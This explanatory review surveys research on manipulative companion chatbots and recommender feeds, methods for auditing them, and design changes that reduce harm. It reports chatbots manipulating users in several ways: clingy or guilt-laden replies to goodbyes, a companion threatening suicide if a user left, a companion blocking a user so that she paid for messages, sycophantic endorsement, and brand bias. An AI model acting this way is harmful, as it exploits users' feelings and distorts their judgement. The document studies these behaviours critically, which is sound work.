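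De Freitas and colleagues first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot by searching conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye", "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot online since 2008. The share was 11.5% in 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing app, and 11.8% in data from an earlier experiment. The share passed 50% in the longest conversations, partly because they contain more words that could match, but the people who talk most may also signal most clearly that they are about to leave.

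The researchers then tested how six popular apps reply to goodbyes, collecting 200 replies from each. No real users took part, although the paper's abstract calls these 1,200 "real farewells". GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative.

The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, which the researchers included for contrast because it focuses on mental health, produced none. The average is 37.4% without Flourish and 31.2% with it. The first version of the paper gave 43%, and the latest version does not explain the change. The older figure may have excluded both Chai and Flourish, since the average for the other four apps is 43.4%.

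Advertising alone does not explain the differences between the apps, since PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads but Chai had by far the lowest rate of clingy goodbyes. On Character.ai, users create the characters, so a clingy goodbye may come from a personality another user wrote. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay, but one app is not enough to tell which of its differences from the others matters.

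### What the replies did

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them in online experiments. The final samples in three experiments total 3,458 American adults (the abstract gives 3,300). The table combines the audit of the apps with two of these experiments. In one, people chatted with a bot and said goodbye. In the other, they read a goodbye from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

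| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 47.9 (not significant) |
| Emotional neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
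| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 | 43.0 (not significant) |
| Restraint: "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |

The shares total more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The paper's best-known claim, that manipulative goodbyes raised engagement "by up to 14×", refers to the rise from 0.23 messages to 3.60. The ratio is large because people who received a plain goodbye wrote almost nothing more. In absolute terms, "one more thing" led to about three extra messages and 82 extra seconds.

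The researchers asked participants about enjoyment, guilt, curiosity and anger, and found that neither enjoyment nor guilt helped to explain why people kept talking. For all five tactics, angrier participants sent more messages and wrote more words but did not stay longer, as one would expect if they sent a quick retort and left. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

Curiosity explained a small part of the effect of "one more thing". In another experiment, with 1,160 people, that reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged at about 57, but differences in curiosity accounted for only six or seven seconds of extra conversation. Some of the rest may be due to politeness, and some to the fact that users must stay for at least one more message to find out what the "one more thing" is. The tactic worked equally well after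 five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it does not depend on a long relationship.

The wish to quit rose sharply after the needy and forceful replies. These ratings came from people who had read two lines of dialogue from a fictional app, so they are weak evidence of how many real customers would leave. Still, "one more thing", the tactic that held people longest, was also one of the two that did not detectably increase the wish to quit. A company that tried all five tactics and kept whichever raised engagement without driving customers away would probably end up with it. Participants did rate this reply as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, so De Freitas and colleagues go slightly too far in suggesting that such subtle tactics may escape detection.

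### Romantic relationships

Some people talk to the same companion chatbot for a year or more, which gives it many chances to influence them besides the moment they say goodbye. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot as young adults, mostly between 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats in an optional diary study. Six had relationships with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

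Many companion chatbots expressed needs that only the user could meet. When one student mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He responded by asking what was worrying it. Another participant's companion kept asking her to swear that she loved him. A third participant's companion sent her phone notifications while she was visiting her human boyfriend, including, "Oh, why are you with a person and not me right now?"

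In the case most clearly linked to money, a companion blocked a woman after arguments. Winning it back used up her free daily messages, and she then had to pay for more. Another woman tried to leave a possessive companion on Character.AI, and it replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew it was not a person, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off trying another companion.

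Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns", a kind of dark pattern. Dark patterns are designs that get users to do what they would not choose if an app presented the choice fairly. This kind exploits people's impulse to build and look after relationships, to benefit the product at the user's expense. Websites have long used a crude version, such as making customers who refuse an offer click "No, I like paying full price". A chatbot can keep up the pressure for months and adapt it to whatever the user has just said.

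The sixteen interviews show that these things happen on more than one service and what they feel like to the person involved, but not how common they are. The researchers recruited through online communities and approached people who had posted publicly about their relationships with chatbots, and participants chose which chats to share. Casual users may have had much less eventful experiences.

The study is also weak evidence about what companies intend. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions "are designed to hold onto their users", but they saw only conversations, not the companies' instructions or training. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so the model may have been playing that role. Nearly every companion reply ended with a question, but friends also ask questions, and a transcript does not always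 show whether the user wanted to continue.

Ten of the 16 relationships were ongoing, and participants described feeling comforted. One autistic man said his companion understood his family problems, and he thought the $40 he paid was well spent.

### Always on your side

Participants also liked being told they were right. One said that if she described a problem with her boyfriend, her companion would say the boyfriend was wrong. General-purpose chatbots do this too. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

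In one test from a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues gave AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had voted that the poster behaved badly in every case, but the models told the poster they were not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

The preprint also describes two experiments on how such agreement affects people. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. Some got a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, and others got one that agreed less readily. Afterwards, those with the sycophantic chatbot were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The difference in willingness was about half a point on a seven-point scale.

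In the other experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a stranger's dispute and read a single reply. The sycophantic version reduced willingness to make amends by 28%. The effect may be smaller in real conflicts, because people can weigh a chatbot's opinion against what they already know about their own friends and partners.

Neither experiment included people who received no advice. In the imagined disputes, the alternative reply told people they were in the wrong, so some of the gap may come from frank advice making people more willing to apologise, rather than flattery making them less willing. The researchers also measured intentions immediately afterwards and did not find out whether anyone apologised.

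Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Training on users' ratings therefore tends to produce flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. If someone consults a companion chatbot after every quarrel, such replies could gradually make their human relationships harder while the chatbot remains easy to talk to, but nobody has followed people for long enough to test this.

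### Do companions make people lonelier?

Companion chatbots can also relieve loneliness, at least for a while. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier experiments, in which talking to a companion reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. It helped about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube videos. In one experiment, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, and the conversations continued to help.

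A study needs to last longer than a week to show what happens when a chatbot becomes part of someone's life. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and separately to discuss personal subjects, impersonal ones or anything they liked.

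On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the study, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as holidays or the time of year, caused these changes.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. This is the study's most widely quoted result, but it is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Although the researchers controlled for how lonely each person was at the start, other factors could still explain the result. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier by the fourth.

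The differences between the assigned versions were small. People who spoke to the expressive voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, so the more humanlike version did not do more harm. People assigned personal subjects were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent.

Even these comparisons are less reliable than random assignment would normally make them, because they compare people who used the chatbot for the same length of time, and the version affected how long people used it. People spent 6.2 minutes a day talking with the expressive voice and 4.4 minutes a day typing. Someone who typed for six minutes was therefore unusually keen, and may have differed in other ways from the start from a typical user of the expressive voice who talked for just as long. More than 70% of participants had never used a companion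 app, so the study mainly shows how ordinary people respond to a short daily task.

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had themselves chosen to use the companion service Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared chats. Only 11.8% of the users said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their most-used chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

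People who used chatbots for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users. This held whether researchers identified them by their stated purpose, their descriptions or their chats. In the survey, heavier overall use was associated with higher wellbeing, so hours of use are a poor guide to harm here too.

The link between wellbeing and disclosure, meaning how willing people were to share personal thoughts and feelings with a chatbot, also differed between groups. Among users who did not mainly want companionship, more disclosure went with slightly higher wellbeing, with a coefficient of 0.08. For those who did, the coefficient was 0.38 lower, at −0.30, so more disclosure went with lower wellbeing.

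This finding, which attracted attention in 2026, rests on only about 133 people, the 11.8% who put companionship first. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers identified companionship users by how they described their chatbots. Stanford University (2026) reports that Zhang and Zhao suspect chatbots may respond badly to emotional confidences and cannot share anything of their own in return. But unhappy people also have more painful things to disclose. In the high-disclosure chats, about 61% of the content concerned emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts, and much of this distress probably came before the chats.

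The survey also found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. This suggests that loneliness leads people to chatbots, but a single survey cannot show whether chatbots then make them lonelier. The gap in wellbeing between people with many close ties and people with few was about the same whether or not they used chatbots for companionship, which is some evidence that chatbots are a poor substitute for friends.

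Researchers can better judge whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first by surveying the same people repeatedly. If loneliness in January predicts more chatbot use in July among people who used chatbots equally in January, loneliness probably came first. The reverse test checks whether, among people who were equally lonely in January, those who used chatbots more were lonelier in July. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, which suggests that lonely people turned to chatbots for company and that this use may then have made them lonelier. A move to a new city could still produce the same pattern by increasing both loneliness and chatbot use over several months.

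A companion chatbot can comfort someone in the short term and still harm them in the long term. An evening chat may cheer someone up but replace a phone call that would have kept a friendship going, and after a year of such evenings they may have fewer people to call. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports a similar pattern from a study of social media posts. Chen and Hiniker also cite a 2026 randomised trial by Jiang and colleagues in which a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from human relationships, though only for some groups.

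The strength of people's attachment to chatbots is easy to overstate. A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found no proof that people form true attachments to chatbots or that a distinct chatbot addiction exists. Participants in Fang and colleagues' study also scored low on emotional dependence, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after a week. But few of them used companion apps, and a person can lose sleep or friends because of a chatbot without meeting the criteria for an addiction.

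A more decisive experiment would recruit lonely people, give a randomly chosen half of them a companion for a year, and vary whether the companion tried to keep them talking. Companies could also compare versions of their own apps that respond differently to a goodbye. Outside researchers have much less data because conversations with chatbots are private. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a team at Carnegie Mellon University that is instead reading court documents from cases of alleged harm and simulating conversations with artificial users. Court documents can show in detail how a relationship with a chatbot went wrong, but they leave out people who were helped by one or who lost interest and deleted it, because those people have no reason to sue.

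## How can an outsider tell whether a system manipulates its users?

Suppose someone watches videos until two in the morning. An investigator can record how long they watched, but not what they would have done with a different feed. They might have gone to bed at eleven, or watched television until two. The investigator also needs to know whether the person wanted to stay up, since people sometimes give up sleep for things they think are worth it.

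A company can run an A/B test to find out what people would otherwise have done. Platforms routinely run such experiments but restrict outsiders' access to the results, as Pappalardo and colleagues note. Outsiders also lack control over the system, so each of their methods recovers only part of what a company could measure directly.

### Test accounts

Researchers can create accounts, operate them with software, and record what the platform shows. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, did this with TikTok's main feed and found a way to copy an account's history. They recorded the messages in which the app reports what an account has watched, altered them to appear to come from a new account, and sent them again. TikTok then personalised the new account's feed as if that account had watched the same videos. Researchers can make two such copies behave differently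 and compare what each is shown, which they cannot do with a real person.

The accounts first searched for a topic and watched 25 of the results. They then went through 200 videos in the feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Sports betting made up 44.5% of the feed for an account trained this way, compared with 1.5% for an account that skipped everything.

Next, the researchers tested how an account could remove a topic from its feed. Among copies of an account trained on cooking, those that kept watching cooking videos got a feed that was 30.5% cooking. Skipping the videos reduced this to 16%, and marking them "Not Interested" reduced it to 4.75%, about the level for an account with no history. However, users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video to find the "Not Interested" button, and it reduced the topic more than skipping did in only 10 of 15 later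 runs across three topics.

In the last stage, some accounts that had been rejecting a topic began watching it again. In all five runs, among accounts that had rejected cooking only by skipping videos, those that resumed watching were shown significantly more cooking videos than those that kept skipping. The same happened in four of five runs for fitness and two of five for sports betting. This difference was less common among accounts that had used "Not Interested".

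A relapse of this kind would be bad for someone trying to stop gambling, but convenient for someone who had started cooking again. The accounts also watched every video they recognised as being on the topic, which is a much stronger signal than watching one in a weak moment. The audit shows how TikTok responds to behaviour, and that leaving a topic can take continued effort. Because it used test accounts, it cannot show how the feed affects people, such as whether they lose sleep or regret what they watched.

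Audits also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier studies after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. Repeating them took about nine person-months. It also found signs that TikTok's recommender may ignore some actions by automated accounts. If so, an auditor using such accounts could wrongly conclude that a button does nothing.

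### Real people's histories and feeds

Europeans can ask a platform for a copy of their personal data and pass it on to researchers. Vombatkere and colleagues (2024) sorted the recommended videos in donated TikTok histories into those that matched an interest the user had already shown and those that introduced something new. According to *AutoLike* (2025), the study found that 30% to 50% of the content was personalised, and that liking videos and following accounts had the most influence.

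Donated histories show what real people saw over months, including late at night. They do not show which videos TikTok considered and rejected, or what the person would have watched instead. Volunteers may also differ from other users. Some of the most important posts may be gone by the time researchers look for them. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, avoided this problem by saving posts as test accounts received them. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts in that study became inaccessible within weeks, and that the rate was roughly double for political posts.

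A browser extension can also change the feed. Piccardi and colleagues, for example, used one to move hostile posts up or down on X. By randomly assigning users to different feeds, researchers can measure the effect on real people without the platform's cooperation. However, an extension can rearrange only the posts that the platform has already sent, and it usually works only in a desktop browser. About two-thirds of TikTok's traffic, for instance, comes from mobile devices.

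Researchers can find out what people say they want by asking them, as Milli and colleagues did when they compared Twitter's ranking with users' stated preferences. A gap between the two shows that the system isn't giving people what they say they want, but a crude system could produce the same gap without exploiting anyone. A small gap doesn't rule out manipulation either. If a feed has changed what users like, they may sincerely ask for what it now shows them, so researchers would need to have asked them before the change.

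### Documents from court cases

Lawsuits can reveal what a company measured and what its staff knew. In the Sky Betting case, the court learned how the company's models had classified a problem gambler. An outsider with test accounts could hardly have discovered this, because the classification depended on years of a real person's betting.

Internal company documents quoted in court filings are better evidence of what a company knew and why it acted than of how its product affected users. Lawyers also select the passages that help their side. The filing about Meta's Project Mercury, for example, gave no effect size.

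### Auditing a reward schedule

George and colleagues propose a way to look for steering in records of behaviour. An auditor would fit a very small neural network to each user's sequence of choices and rewards, and calculate how inclined the user is to repeat a choice that repeatedly goes unrewarded. The auditor would then compare the results with the natural range among people who aren't being steered. Users far outside that range might be responding to a manipulated reward schedule.

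The researchers developed the method on the two-square and space-bar tasks, though they call it deployable. On a feed, the auditor would have to decide what counts as a choice and whether a funny video, a like or a reply counts as a reward. A reference group would also be hard to find, because nearly everyone on a platform sees a feed that the company has tuned for engagement. Some users will also look unusual by chance. If the auditor flags the most extreme 1% of the natural range, that will include about 10,000 of every million unmanipulated users, so only a count clearly above that would suggest manipulation.

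Records of the rewards a system held back would allow a more direct check. Such records exposed the strategy of Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, which placed rewards on the square it was steering people away from when they were unlikely to choose it. For a social media app, the check would compare the time when a friend liked a post with the time when the app told the user, but only the company has both times. If the delays were longest for users who were about to drift away, and ended just as they did, that would suggest the app was timing notifications to keep them.

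### Scripted tests for chatbots

Chatbots are easier to test than feeds because anyone can message one and read the reply. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, wrote example prompts meant to draw out six kinds of dark pattern, had language models generate more in the same style, and reviewed the results. They sent the final 660 prompts to 14 models, now long superseded, and collected one reply per prompt from each model. Three of the tested models graded all 9,240 replies.

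Three people rated 1,680 of the replies to check the graders. The table shows the agreement between people and graders as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Pattern | What graders looked for | Replies with the pattern | Kappa for the three graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it | 79% | 0.42–0.56 |
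| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship that could increase use | 77% | 0.62–0.72 |
| Harmful generation | Producing dangerous or misleading material | 55% | 0.90–0.98 |
| Anthropomorphism | Presenting itself as a person | 35% | 0.64–0.75 |
| Brand bias | Favouring its own maker's products | 29% | 0.44–0.49 |
| Sycophancy | Bending the truth to support the user's beliefs | 13% | 0.27–0.73 |

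Simple agreement can be misleading when a pattern is rare. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the graders, agreed with people on 89% of the sycophancy ratings. But a grader that answered "no" every time would also be right about most replies. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance agreement was about 85%, so kappa is (0.89 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85), or about 0.27. Graders may also favour models from their own family. Gemini rated replies from Gemini models as less biased towards their maker than the other two graders did.

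The prompts were designed to provoke dark patterns, so the overall rate of 48% does not show how often they occur in ordinary conversations. Some categories also fit the word "manipulation" poorly. A chatbot that writes a misleading essay on request may harm readers, but it has not manipulated the user who asked for it. In one of the retention prompts, a user who has had a terrible day says, "i could really use a friend right now". A kind reply could count as fostering friendship, but a colder one would not obviously be better. Kran and colleagues also conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their makers' products, but the models' replies alone cannot establish this.

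DarkBench tests a chatbot with one message and one reply, so it misses manipulation that depends on a relationship. A companion chatbot might politely let new users leave and start pleading with them to stay only after a month, when they have become attached. The test would also miss targeting like that in Williams and colleagues' experiment, where the chatbot gave harmful advice only to the few users who would welcome it. It could not include companies' private instructions to their chatbots either, though these can change a model's behaviour completely.

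Longer tests could use a simulated user who returns every day, mentions a lonely weekend and eventually tries to leave. These tests would show how the chatbot's behaviour changes, but not how it affects people, such as whether they lose touch with friends. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign volunteers to different versions of the chatbot and follow them for months.

### The right to platform data

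The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of the data they lack. Its Article 40 covers platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use each month. Researchers must use the data to study "systemic risks", which include serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of covered search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so Article 40 now applies to a chatbot. It would not cover a companion app with a user base below that threshold, even if people spent many hours on it.

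Article 40 provides two routes to platform data. Under one, available since 2023, researchers can apply directly to a platform for data that is already public. X accepted only 4.7% of applications in May 2024, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026). It has since promised the Commission faster and free access.

Researchers who are given access may still receive incomplete data. Bekavac and Mayer compared what two test accounts saw during election campaigns with what Meta and TikTok supplied through their official research tools. Meta's tool left out 49% of the Instagram posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. TikTok's tool provided 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends to a user's browser. Much of the missing information concerns the platforms' own decisions, such as whether they have reduced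 a post's reach. These figures come from one politically focused account on each platform, and both companies have since changed their rules. Still, missing information of this kind would hamper any study of ranking.

The second route opened in October 2025 and covers internal data, which matter more for detecting manipulation. Researchers apply through a national regulator, usually Ireland's, because most of the large platforms have their European base there. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe applying on the first day for TikTok data about paid political content. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator rejected the request on five of seven criteria. The applicants had failed to prove that they were researchers, because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. They accept much of the blame and advise others to treat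 an application as a legal procedure and get help from their university's lawyers and security staff.

Regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for access to data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). None had succeeded by mid-September, according to a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller that Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Funding is another obstacle, because researchers often need data to win a grant and a grant to get through the application for data, according to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025).

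Weller also said that researchers had asked for the results of platforms' A/B tests. These would be especially valuable because they contain the missing comparison with what people did under a different version. The platforms' published risk reports cannot replace these results because they do not establish whether users are safe, as Scott and Jahangir (2026) note in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Regulators can demand more than researchers can, including explanations of algorithms. In November 2026, the EU told TikTok to change its feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

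### Enough evidence for a finding

A convincing case needs evidence for each part of the definition of manipulation. For example, if an app sends alerts at midnight, withholding them from a random half of users would show whether the alerts keep people up. If users had said beforehand that they wanted to be asleep by eleven, and said the next day that they regretted staying up, the extra use would go against their reflective preferences.

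The alerts might still have worked because they offered something people had good reason to see. An investigator could test this by comparing informative alerts with empty ones such as "See what you missed". If the empty ones worked just as well, especially on people who had repeatedly tried to cut down, the alerts more likely worked by exploiting a weakness. The investigator could then check the company's records for evidence of whose interests the alerts served, such as whether it had trained the system to increase return visits and kept the alerts after users complained. The investigator could find that the system manipulated users without proof that anyone planned the harm, though such proof would matter for blame.

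De Freitas and colleagues showed that popular apps send clingy replies when users say goodbye, and that these replies can prolong conversations. This is part of the evidence needed to show manipulation, but nobody outside the companies knows whether regular users stay longer and regret it, or whether training rewarded the replies because they kept users talking.

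## Which changes to products reduce the harm?

A company can reduce harm by changing the score it trains its system to raise, or by changing the interface around the system, such as its alerts, counters and delays. Changing the score addresses the cause more directly, because a score based on engagement rewards a system for holding people's attention whether or not they are glad of it later. Interface changes are easier to test, and outside researchers have tried several on real users.

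### Penalising preference shifts

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender hardened its users' politics because doing so earned clicks and cost nothing. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed giving such shifts a cost. A simplified version of their objective is

score = engagement − λ × shift

"Shift" is how far the recommender moves users' preferences from a baseline that its designers consider safe, and λ is how much engagement they would give up to avoid one unit of shift. A policy's score is its engagement minus λ times its shift. Suppose policy X produces engagement of 10 and a shift of 4, while policy Y produces 8 and 1. X scores 10 − 4λ and Y scores 8 − λ, so Y scores higher when λ exceeds 2/3. For example, X scores 8 and Y scores 7.5 at λ = 0.5, while X scores 6 and Y scores 7 at λ = 1.

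Designers need to estimate how a recommender will shift users' preferences before they release it, although nobody can observe preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders offered and what users chose. The network learns to estimate each user's current preferences by using them to predict the user's next choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it make an offer to a simulated user, use the network to simulate the choice, add both to the user's history, and repeat.

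They use two baselines. The first is the user's preferences at the start. Tastes also change for ordinary reasons, so the second is how preferences would drift if the items were chosen at random, a rough substitute for having no recommender. The shift is the difference between how much the user values the recommended items now and how much someone with the baseline preferences would value them. For example, the shift is large if a user comes to love angry videos that they would once have skipped.

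The researchers tested the idea on simulated users:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the same items by users' original tastes | Value by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises the next choice only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced the planning recommender's engagement by about 30%, but led it to choose items that users would also have valued before it influenced them. The test favoured the penalty, because the researchers had made users with certain tastes more predictable, so the unpenalised recommender could gain engagement by pushing everyone towards those tastes. The random baseline would also be an odd guide on a real platform, where most randomly selected videos would not interest the user.

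The penalty would also discourage some welcome changes of preference, such as the large shift in someone who discovers a love of cooking after seeing a few cooking videos. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that analysing causes alone cannot separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones, and that a system also has to learn people's "meta-preferences", meaning their preferences about their own preferences. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this objection. They say their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that they don't want a system that tries to keep people's tastes fixed.

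Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also tell users what it has inferred about them, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them correct it. They acknowledge that a system might defeat these safeguards by also changing users' meta-preferences, which are their preferences about what they want to prefer. Asking users before the change would therefore be safer than asking afterwards, as would asking about broad directions, such as more cooking or less dieting, rather than every video.

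A designer could combine the two proposals by penalising only shifts that users have not endorsed. If users had asked in advance for three of policy X's four units of shift, X would score 10 − λ and beat Y at any value of λ. Neither paper tests this combination.

### Asking users what they want to see

Companies already take reflective preferences into account in a simpler way, by asking users about individual posts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which used such surveys in ranking. The platform asks a small random sample of users a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" It then trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and adds the prediction to the scoring rule alongside the predicted likes and comments.

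Facebook tried this with political posts in 2020, and views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. But the predictions are often poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. People also answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry, and on five-point scales they rarely choose anything below four.

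People's considered answers can also be biased. When Milli and colleagues reordered tweets by what users said they wanted, hostility fell mainly because posts from the other political side disappeared, along with their attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. In a modified version, the researchers put less hostile posts first when a user had rated posts equally, which greatly reduced attacks on the other side without showing people more posts from their own. They had only about 20 tweets per person to rearrange, so a platform choosing from thousands might get different results.

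### Ranking for agreement across groups

Another approach, bridging-based ranking, favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. A 2020 internal Facebook study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that comments tended to be of much higher quality if they drew responses from a politically mixed audience.

The largest public test of this and similar ideas is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition for new ranking algorithms. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the results in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. 9,386 Americans installed a browser extension that changed their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of five new rankings or, for comparison, the platforms' normal ranking. The experiment lasted six months, from before the 2024 presidential election until after the inauguration.

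On average, the new rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as it normally grows in two and a half years. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. The rankings had no detectable effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

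Two of the five rankings reduced polarisation by a statistically significant amount when considered separately. One moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insults and outrage down (−0.042 standard deviations). The other added articles from a politically varied list of news organisations (−0.044). Moving constructive posts up without moving hostile ones down had no significant effect, but the study was too small to show that any ranking worked better than the others.

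Overall, users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline came mainly from the added news and from a ranking that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. The ranking that moved insults down did not significantly worsen users' experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five.

The effects might be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and could not change what politicians and journalists chose to post. But unless the platform told its users, it would be changing their political feelings without their knowledge, which would be a problem even if most people approved of the direction. The team's next project avoids this. According to *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, several members are building feeds for Bluesky,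 a social network whose users can choose how the posts they see are ranked.

### Pauses and time limits

A much simpler change is to make an app slower to open. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) tested this with 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17. They installed an app called one sec, which recorded their social media use for two weeks and then began to interrupt it. One randomly chosen group had to wait six seconds each time they opened a social media app, then confirm that they still wanted to use it. A second group had to say how long they planned to stay, and complete a small task if they wanted more time. A third group had to say why they were opening the app and how they felt, but only every fifth time.

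Over the next four weeks, daily use fell by 36% in the group that waited and 31% in the group that planned. For someone who had been spending three hours a day on social media, that is about an hour less. The third group's use barely changed, so school terms or holidays probably don't explain the fall in the others. Asking people about their reasons more often may work better. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* describes another app, MindPhone. When people unlock their phones, it asks what they intend to do, and it reduced habitual use over 14 days.

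The teenagers who had to wait opened social media 59% less often, but each visit lasted 40% longer. A pause seems to prevent many habitual visits but leave infinite scroll and autoplay just as effective on anyone who does open the app. Planning reduced use most among teenagers with low self-control, by 36%, compared with 25% among those with high self-control.

The teenagers were as satisfied with social media afterwards as before, and felt no less connected to others. This suggests that they had not valued the lost time much. But their wellbeing and sense of control did not improve. The time between their last use at night and their first use the next day grew by about 15 minutes, although the study did not measure whether they slept longer.

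The daily use limits that Allcott and colleagues tested still reduced use after 12 weeks, and 89% of the people who could set them did so. Reminders that people can dismiss seem to do less. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority notes that TikTok's daily time-limit reminders for teenagers appear to have had minimal effect. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* tested built-in iPhone features that were easy to opt out of, and participants' old patterns began to return after a few days.

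Less time on an app does not always mean less compulsive use. Wellspent, an app that fills the screen with a message when users reach a limit they have set, reduced users' time on the social media apps they found most problematic. But *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports no significant improvement in problematic use of those apps or in people's confidence that they could control it.

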